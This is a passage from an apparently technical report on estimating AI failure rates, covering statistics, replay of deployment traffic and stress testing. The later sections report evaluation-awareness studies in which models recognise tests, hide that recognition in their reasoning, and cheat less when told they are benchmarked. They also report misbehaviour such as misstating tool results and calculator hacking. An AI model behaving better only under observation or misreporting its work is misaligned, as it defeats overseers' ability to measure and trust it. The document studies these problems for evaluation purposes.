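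Many evaluators still omit the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now automates the calculation, but the correction needs enough groups to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 as the usual minimum, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

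Neither standard error helps when every trial succeeds. Every deviation from the average is then zero, so both standard errors are zero, and reporting them would imply certainty that the model never fails.

### Counting conditions instead of users

Suppose a common cause of failure occurs on rare days and affects every user. On a day without it, a million users provide a million observations of the model in ordinary conditions but none in the bad condition. That day counts as a single trial for estimating how often the bad condition occurs. A hundred days without the bad condition therefore put an upper bound of about 3% on its daily probability, whether the developer observed a thousand users or a billion.

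Rare events take far longer to rule out. For an event that happens once every ten years on average, the rule of three requires about 30 years without one. A 100-day test would miss it 97% of the time. In the example of one bad day in 10,000, it would take about 82 years without a bad day to establish that bad days are no more frequent than that.

Even counting days can overstate the evidence, because some causes last longer than a day. Anthropic's faulty instruction to Claude Code, for example, stayed in place for four days. If the danger is a bad update, the developer should count updates instead. If a developer released four versions in those 100 days and all of them were good, the upper bound on the chance that a release is bad is 53%.

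| What the trials share | Independent trials in the 100 days | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| The day, with ρ = 0.01 | about 9,900 | about 0.03% |
| The day, and a bad day fails everyone | 100 | about 3% |
| The release, and a bad release fails everyone | 4 | about 53% |

All four rows describe the same million failure-free trials. Which row the developer should use depends on what could make the model fail, and the developer cannot learn that from the trials.

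Adding users helps if they face different conditions. Storms, for instance, usually affect one region at a time, so watching 50 distant cities for 100 days gives up to 5,000 independent city-days. That puts an upper bound of about 0.06% on the chance of a damaging storm in a given city on a given day. Adding users within the same 50 cities would not lower that bound.

### Software that must almost never fail

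In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability that flight-control software needs. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the software would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

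Testing extra copies of a model adds evidence only to the extent that the copies fail independently. Ten thousand copies that receive the same inputs will fail on the same inputs, so testing them all would provide about as much evidence as testing one.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid the wait. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six faults from a program had reduced its failure probability per input to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

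One proposal for making software more reliable was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But testers would have to show that the failures are independent, which is as hard as testing directly for such a low failure rate. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would then predict a joint failure about once in several billion hours. If the versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

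The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day, but can process ten a second in testing, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. Developers of many AI models can similarly run years' worth of requests in a few hours. But these tests cover only the conditions included in the requests, and someone still has to check the answers.

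Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no information about the rate, the chance that a system runs for a further time t without failure, after a failure-free time t₀, is

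t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 100 days without a failure, the chance of another 100 is only one in two. An observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to be equally confident of a billion more.

The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly had a long record of meeting a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

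Self-driving cars present the same problem in miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how far such cars would have to drive to prove their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, obtained these distances:

| What the test would establish with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
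|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| A rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. They thought it might be possible for crashes, though unreported crashes complicate the comparison with human drivers. They give an estimate of 382 actual crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, twice the reported figure.

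A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about 46 days, but all in one season and perhaps with one version of the software. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that comparing such cars with human drivers requires that they face the same range and frequency of conditions. However many miles Waymo's taxis had driven under working traffic lights, those miles gave little evidence of how the taxis would handle the San Francisco power cut.

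How much these limits matter depends on the reliability required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. British nuclear guidelines, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not allow plant designers to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. By the rule of three, demonstrating that level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible if testers can generate demands realistic and varied enough to count as separate trials.

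### Evidence from outside the test record

One objection to mileage calculations is that they ignore everything else developers know about the car. A mailing-list contributor argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much confidence driving adds to what those precautions already justify. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

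In the simplest case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior evidence counts as extra failure-free time. If an operator treats 900 clean days with an earlier version as fully relevant, the chance of another 100 clean days after a 100-day test rises from 50% to 91%. But the operator has to judge whether the earlier record is relevant, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software.

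A developer's history of good releases is also evidence, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose each release has the same unknown chance of being good, and the observer initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. After n good releases, the chance that the next one is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten good releases in a row, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of being bad. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining this kind of evidence with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

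Engineers can also argue from a system's design. *Design for validation*, a paper on avionics, recommends building systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can determine accurately. Suppose a model recommends drug doses, and a separate short program rejects any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers can examine the short program completely, and its limit applies to every patient even when the model fails for all of them at once. However, the program would still accept a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient.

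A mathematical proof can strengthen such an argument. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that there were no practical problems for which proofs gave nearly complete assurance. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* notes that the seL4 project has since shown that engineers can prove substantial guarantees for real systems. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which developers of learned models often lack. They could prove that the dose limiter works, but would struggle to state what a proof of the model's medical judgement should establish.

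Testers can also create the rare condition deliberately. For example, a company testing self-driving cars could turn off the traffic lights on a test track instead of waiting for a power cut. About 300 sufficiently varied runs without a failure would put the failure rate during outages below 1% with 95% confidence, and the company could use the electricity supplier's records to estimate how often outages happen.

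Kaur calculates how many ordinary test prompts a well-aimed test can replace. Suppose a team of testers would get harmful answers from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team gets no harmful answers, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds as much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them, all without a harmful answer, if each prompt drew one from an unsafe model 0.1% of the time and from an acceptable model 0.05% of the time. The team's whole attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts it sends, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The 90% figure must be measured on a model known to be unsafe, and it will be too high if the model under test detects the attempt and behaves better than usual.

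Testers can create only the conditions they think of. For other conditions, they still have to rely on the operating record, which contains no sign of a common cause that has not yet occurred.

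## Estimating failure rates on inputs that differ from the test set

A test measures a model's failure rate on the test inputs. If an operator knows how the inputs in use will differ, they can often correct that rate without running the model again. Otherwise, they can test the model on a sample of real inputs. Both methods produce forecasts, which are accurate only to the extent that future inputs resemble those already collected.

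### Importance weighting

The camera system in the earlier example errs on 1% of daytime images (type A) and 20% of night images (type B). Its test set was 90% daytime, but one customer's images are half daytime and half night. To correct for the difference, an analyst gives each test case a weight, which is the probability of that input in use divided by its probability in the test:

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x).

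Statisticians call this importance weighting, and Shimodaira's correction for training data uses the same ratio. To see why it works, let e(x) be the probability that the model errs on input x. The error rate in use is the sum of P_use(x)e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_test(x) gives

error rate in use = Σ P_test(x) w(x) e(x),

which is an average over the test distribution. The analyst can therefore estimate it from the test, by adding up the weights of the cases that the model got wrong and dividing by the number of cases. In a test of 1,000 images with exactly the expected number of errors, the calculation looks like this:

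| Image type | Test cases | Weight | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (day) | 900 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 9 | 5 |
| B (night) | 100 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | | 29 | 105 |

The weighted errors come to 10.5%, which is the customer's actual rate.

The correction costs precision, because 100 night images now have to represent half of the customer's traffic. The usual measure of the loss is an effective sample size,

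n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which here is 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360. Even that is optimistic. The formula assumes that results vary equally for every kind of case, whereas here the night images have both the large weights and most of the errors. The standard error of the corrected rate is 2.0 percentage points, about what 230 independent images from the customer's own site would give. If the testers had collected 500 images of each type, it would have been 0.9 points.

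The method fails when the test set has no cases of a kind that occurs in use, because P_test(x) is then zero and the weight is undefined. Suppose the customer's images are 45% day, 45% night and 10% snow, and the test set had no snow. The day and night images contribute 9.45 percentage points of error and the snow images add between 0 and 10, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 9.5% to 19.5%. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. In this example, that would hide the problem by giving 10.5% again, which is the error rate on the day and night images alone.

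If the test set contained a single snow image, the calculation would be possible but hardly more useful. That image would have a weight of 100, so whether the model got it right would change the estimate by 10 percentage points. The effective sample size would fall to about 80.

Importance weighting also fails when P(y|x) changes, because the weights depend only on the inputs. Suppose the customer decides that people on electric scooters now count as pedestrians, and 5% of the images show a scooter rider but no one on foot. If the model reports no pedestrian in any of these images, these previously correct answers become errors. The error rate in use rises from 10.5% to 15.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 10.5%.

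When a model has many users, a planner needs to know how its error rate varies over time as well as its corrected average. The share of night images rises and falls with the seasons for every customer in a region. If that share is 30% for half the year and 70% for the other half, the average error rate is still 10.5%, but it is 6.7% in one half and 14.3% in the other. In the mixture model, this seasonal change alone produces a failure correlation of about 0.015 between any two customers. An analyst who calculates separate weights for each season can predict this part of the correlation, because it comes from conditions that the test already contains.

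### Replaying real traffic

When inputs fall into a few categories, such as day and night images, an analyst can weight test cases by counting how often each category occurs in the test set and in real use. Conversations with a chatbot are too varied to count this way, but the analyst can instead train a second model to distinguish test inputs from real ones. If that model is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a test input a probability c of being real, the input's weight is c/(1 − c). If the model is nearly always right, however, the two sets barely overlap, and a few test cases receive enormous weights.

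A developer whose product is already in use can avoid weights by drawing the test inputs from its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this for ChatGPT at OpenAI. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and remove the model's reply and everything after it.
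2. Generate a new reply with the candidate model, the one that is awaiting release.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade the replies under fixed instructions and count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies under the same instructions, and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment and misstating a software tool's output. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, because they had improved the replay software in the meantime, but before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

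The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from developers who build products on the models. The results are therefore weakest for organisations that build a model into a product, and each of these organisations may have many users.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI already had a test of "challenging prompts", real requests that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. Williams and colleagues compared this test with replay on disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, in cases where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

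Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the cases are not fully independent, because one change in training can affect several kinds of content. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts on that topic drew no bad answers from any of the models, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, replay predicts nine out of ten correctly and the older test seven.

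Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically come out as 15 or 6.7. The errors varied widely around that median, as these forecasts for GPT-5.4 show:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
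|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of misstated tool results. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search, was 21 times as common as replay predicted.

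A method that takes less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Replay's estimates were closer than this in 11 of the table's 20 categories but no better on average. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't pick the better method for each category. Still, the main reason to run a replay before a release is that it can detect a change, which is impossible using the old rates alone.

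Replay can misestimate a new model's failure rate because the software does not reproduce conditions in the product, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations recorded after its release. Those messages came from the right period, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. Without the software problem, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

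In this study, a change in inputs did less damage than a flaw in the simulation, which engineers can fix more easily. But the inputs had only a few months to change. Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate if models' capabilities suddenly expanded, which might lead people to use them quite differently.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a candidate model with real tools could delete files or leak data during the test. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model, used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the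 time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

### Variation from week to week, and the rarest failures

The researchers also observed that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more between periods in a single model's life than it changed between that model and the next. System-prompt updates and other adjustments may explain part of this variation. In the mixture model, a varying Q represents a risk that rises and falls for everyone, whatever the cause.

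If a misbehaviour occurs in 25 of every 100,000 conversations in half the weeks and in 75 of every 100,000 in the other half, a single forecast of 50 in 100,000 will match the average but miss each week's rate by 25 in 100,000.

According to OpenAI, replay in these experiments also could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a rate of one in 200,000, a service that handles 100 million messages a day would produce 500 failures daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

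Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the skewed sample. This is importance weighting in reverse, because the testers choose P_test(x) to make dangerous inputs common and their weights small. Unlike extrapolation to failures that no tester has seen, this method can only measure failures that appear in the sample.

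### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only the developer has the private traffic, so a regulator or a hospital cannot repeat these replays. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Most conversations are short, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting.

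Forecasts from the public WildChat conversations were less accurate than those from OpenAI's recent traffic, but still somewhat useful. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error factor across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the recent traffic. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

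The errors behind these averages vary widely by kind of behaviour. Six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. People in 2023 seldom gave a chatbot long tasks with tools, so the data contain few situations where those failures arise. As importance weighting would predict, the errors are larger on inputs that are common in use but scarce in the test.

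An outside evaluator also lacks the model's private reasoning, the text it generates before answering, which can show that a false answer was deliberate. In the main study, hiding this text from the grader raised the average error factor for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could have been due to chance. An outside body could use such a replay to find out roughly which failures are common, but it would need recent conversations from its own users to estimate how many failures to expect among them.

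### Tests that grow old

WildChat was two to three years out of date when OpenAI's researchers used it, and it also differed from current traffic in other ways. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of age. They ran 19 open-source models on 12 benchmarks whose questions carry dates, on subjects such as patents, court citations and software vulnerabilities. They treated each model's score on one year's questions as a prediction of its score on a later year's.

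The model stays the same in this design, so any difference in score comes from the questions. Prediction error grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight and, in monthly data, from one month to 48. The largest errors grew fastest. An old test is therefore somewhat less accurate on average and considerably more likely to be badly wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error more than doubled as the test aged from one month to twelve.

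A model's score on older test questions can be too high or too low an estimate of how it will do on newer ones. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, both did worse on newer questions about which scientific papers cite which, but better on newer questions about the news.

Most benchmarks pool questions from many years into one score. Using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third, and using only the latest month's cut it by about a fifth. The researchers also tried forecasting methods that extend the trend in past scores, and all of them beat the latest score alone in the monthly data. However, a benchmark with one month's questions is much smaller than one with ten years' worth, so its score has a larger standard error, which a developer has to weigh against the bias from old questions.

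The conventional random split puts questions from every year in both the training and test data, which hides the effect of time. To measure that effect, the researchers trained a separate small language model on each year's web text and tested every model on every year. Models did best on text from years close to their training year. Their performance dropped more when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older, and a model in use receives newer text.

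A stale test misstates the failure rate for everyone who relies on the model, so planning mistakes do not cancel out across users. If a thousand firms budget for a 2% failure rate from the same old benchmark and the real rate is 4%, they will all be short of staff. Forecasting from trends in test scores helps when the failure rate changes gradually, but no trend in December's scores could have predicted the capture of Maduro.

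### When a model recognises the test

Test inputs also differ from those in real use if they contain signs that they are part of a test. A model that responds to those signs may behave differently in the laboratory and in the product, even though its parameters are the same. This is a covariate shift. The developer needs the failure rate on inputs that the model treats as real use, but the test may contain almost none of them.

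Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests of programming, mathematics and safety. The format often made tests recognisable, for example when a question looked like an exam or required a file called solution.py.

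Weighting cannot fix a test when the model takes almost none of its conversations for real use. In one question-answering test, GPT-5.2 took only four of 360 conversations for real use, and those four would have to represent about 95% of real traffic.

The close match between 5.4% and 5.1% is good evidence for replay, but the comparison was easy. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. A new candidate continues conversations that an older model began, and might detect the difference in style.

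Models can also consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

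A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. A developer who searches only the written reasoning for remarks about tests can therefore miss most cases.

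A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would distort the measured failure rate, but the evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only under observation. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one.

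A small experiment on a newer model gave a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment. They don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

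If the effect is real, it could be large. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of the situations it classifies as tests and 34% of all others, and it classifies 5% of real use as a test. If it classified every case in a test set as a test, the measured cheating rate would be 7%, while the rate in real use would be about 33%.

Developers could measure how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the size nor the direction of this effect. The report states that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Without an estimate of how those choices changed, readers cannot use the audit's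 failure rates to estimate failure rates in deployment.

### A common cause that past traffic does not contain

Replay works best for catching a bad update, because the fault is in the candidate model, ordinary requests are enough to reveal it, and the replay happens before anyone depends on the new version. The more widely such a fault would spread, the easier it is to find. A fault that spoils 5% of ordinary conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 59.

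The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have produced flattering replies in a replay too, but OpenAI would still have needed a grader that counted flattery as a failure or an audit that flagged it as new. The evidence that audits can do this is encouraging but limited. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but this was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the traffic they studied.

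A developer can replay traffic with a new system prompt as easily as with a new model, and the instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code is a reason to do so. Changes to the serving system are harder to catch. The routing error of August 2025 arose in the servers that handled real requests, so a replay on separate machines would have routed each request correctly and missed the error.

New world events are even harder to test for, because no conversations about them exist yet. A replay in early January 2026 of December's ChatGPT conversations would have contained no questions about Maduro's capture, even if OpenAI had replayed every one. In importance-weighting terms, P_test(x) was zero for those questions. An agent's simulated tools have a similar limitation, because the simulator bases its responses on past ones and is unlikely to produce a new kind of outage.

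OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic contained about 700,000 conversations, enough to look for new kinds of misbehaviour as rare as three in 100,000. But the sample covered only two weeks in March 2026. Finding no common cause of failure in 14 days would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of one on a given day is below about 19%.

Even if the sample includes a bad day, an average over the whole period hides it. A developer who records the date of each conversation can calculate the failure rate for each day and estimate how much Q varies.

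Developers could also keep the conversations from past bad days and replay them with each new model. For a power cut or a flood of unusual requests, this would give a reasonable estimate of how well the new model would perform in a repeat, but not of how often to expect one. Replaying works less well for news, because a model whose training data include January 2026 will answer questions about Maduro's capture correctly from memory. Those questions no longer test how it handles an event missing from its training data.

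## Stress testing and the estimation of rare failures

Testers have to create conditions that past traffic does not contain to find out how a model behaves in them. In a stress test, they choose inputs because they are hard, rare or unlike the training data. The test can expose in an afternoon a failure that ordinary traffic would take years to produce. But because the testers chose the inputs, the share that fail is not the failure rate in use.

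*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure at all (falsification), finding the failure most likely to happen in use (most-likely failure analysis), and estimating how often the system fails in total (failure probability estimation). The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers sampling methods for such tasks and then formal methods, which use mathematical reasoning about every state a system could reach.

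The most likely failure can account for only a small part of the total failure probability. Suppose a car's most likely failure has a probability of one in a million per trip, and a thousand other failures each have a probability of one in ten million. The total is then about one in 10,000, and fixing the most likely failure removes only about 1% of the risk.

### Searching for any failure

The methods in the survey treat the system as a black box, so testers can run it in a simulator without knowing how it works inside. They vary the disturbances, which are things around the system that change by chance, such as a pedestrian's walking speed or the noise in a camera image. Let x be all the disturbances in one simulated run, and p(x) the probability of that combination in real use.

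If failures are rare, random runs will almost never produce one. Testers therefore guide the search with a score c(x), which measures how far a run stayed from failure. For a self-driving car, this could be the shortest distance between the car and a pedestrian.

Simulated annealing is one falsification algorithm that uses such a cost. The program starts with some x, changes it slightly to x′ and runs the simulator. If the car hits the pedestrian, the search is over. If x′ only brought them closer together, the program continues from x′. If x′ left them further apart, the program still continues from x′ with probability

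exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))).

With β set to 0.5 per metre, a change that widens the gap from 3 metres to 5 has a 37% chance of being accepted. Accepting some of these changes lets the search escape from dead ends, where every small change widens the gap but a larger one would cause a crash. Testers can raise β as the search goes on to make such steps rarer.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist, because the program may have searched the wrong cases. The failures it does find may not matter. For example, a falsification program will return a crash in which an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, even though no driver could have avoided it.

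### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for the failures most likely to happen. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The program chooses the disturbances one time step at a time, and its reward has these parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose;
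- at the end of the run, a fixed bonus if the system failed;
- at the end of the run, a penalty equal to the miss distance if the system did not fail.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the step rewards add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then to cause it through the most probable sequence.

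Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions and tells them to climb or descend. They had only the compiled software and could not access its internal state, so their program controlled the simulator through the seeds of its random number generator. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has seldom tried.

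In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 in which they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that pilots take to respond, so the pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft. Plain random simulation found no such events in the same computing time. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to cars and reported that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search, and more efficiently.

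The 18% is the success rate of a search that began from positions likely to lead to failure and then steered towards it, not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. The probability densities that the method assigns to the failures can be used to rank them, but do not show how often they occur.

The same search can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in only one of them. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. A developer could use this method before an update to look for requests that the current version handles and the new one does not, since the update would introduce each of these failures for every user at once.

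### Importance sampling of failures

To estimate a failure probability, testers can make dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then correct for this with the importance weights from the previous section. They choose the test distribution, q(x), themselves. After N runs, their estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{run i fails},

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

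Suppose a self-driving taxi gets stuck at a junction only if the traffic lights are dark and the taxi has lost its connection to a remote operator. The lights are dark at one junction in 1,000, the connection is lost at one in 100, and the testers assume these events are independent. In the simulator, the testers give each event a probability of one half.

| Conditions at the junction | Probability in use, p | Probability in the test, q | Weight, p/q | Runs out of 1,000 | Failures |
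|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and connection both working | 0.98901 | 0.25 | 3.96 | 250 | 0 |
| Connection lost only | 0.00999 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 250 | 0 |
| Lights dark only | 0.00099 | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 250 | 0 |
| Lights dark and connection lost | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.00004 | 250 | 250 |

The estimate is 250 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or one failure in 100,000 junctions, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. Plain simulation would need about 33 million runs to be as precise.

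However, that precision depends on the events being independent. A power cut can shut down the lights and the phone masts at the same time. If the connection were always missing when the lights were dark, the taxi would get stuck at one junction in 1,000, a hundred times the estimate. More runs would not reveal this error, because it is in p, which the testers supplied.

A poor choice of q can also hide failures. Suppose the taxi has an unrelated fault that stops it at one in 10,000 ordinary junctions. The true failure rate would then be about eleven times the estimate, but 250 ordinary runs would miss the fault 97.5% of the time. If the fault appeared once, its weight of 3.96 would push the estimate to 0.4%, about 36 times the true rate. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign of a bad q, and mention a safeguard that combines the weighted estimate with one from ordinary random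 runs.

In theory, the best q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight and the estimate would have no random error, but testers would need to know the failure probability already to construct this q. The cross-entropy method approximates it iteratively. The program starts with a q close to p, draws runs from it, selects the fraction that came nearest to failure, adjusts q to make similar runs more common, and repeats. When each run takes a lot of computation, testers can also fit a faster statistical approximation to the simulator and use it to predict where failures lie. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach.

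### Equal test scores, unequal stress tests

All of these methods examine one particular model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that the results may not carry over when a developer retrains the model on the same data with the same code, even if the new model gets the same score on held-out data.

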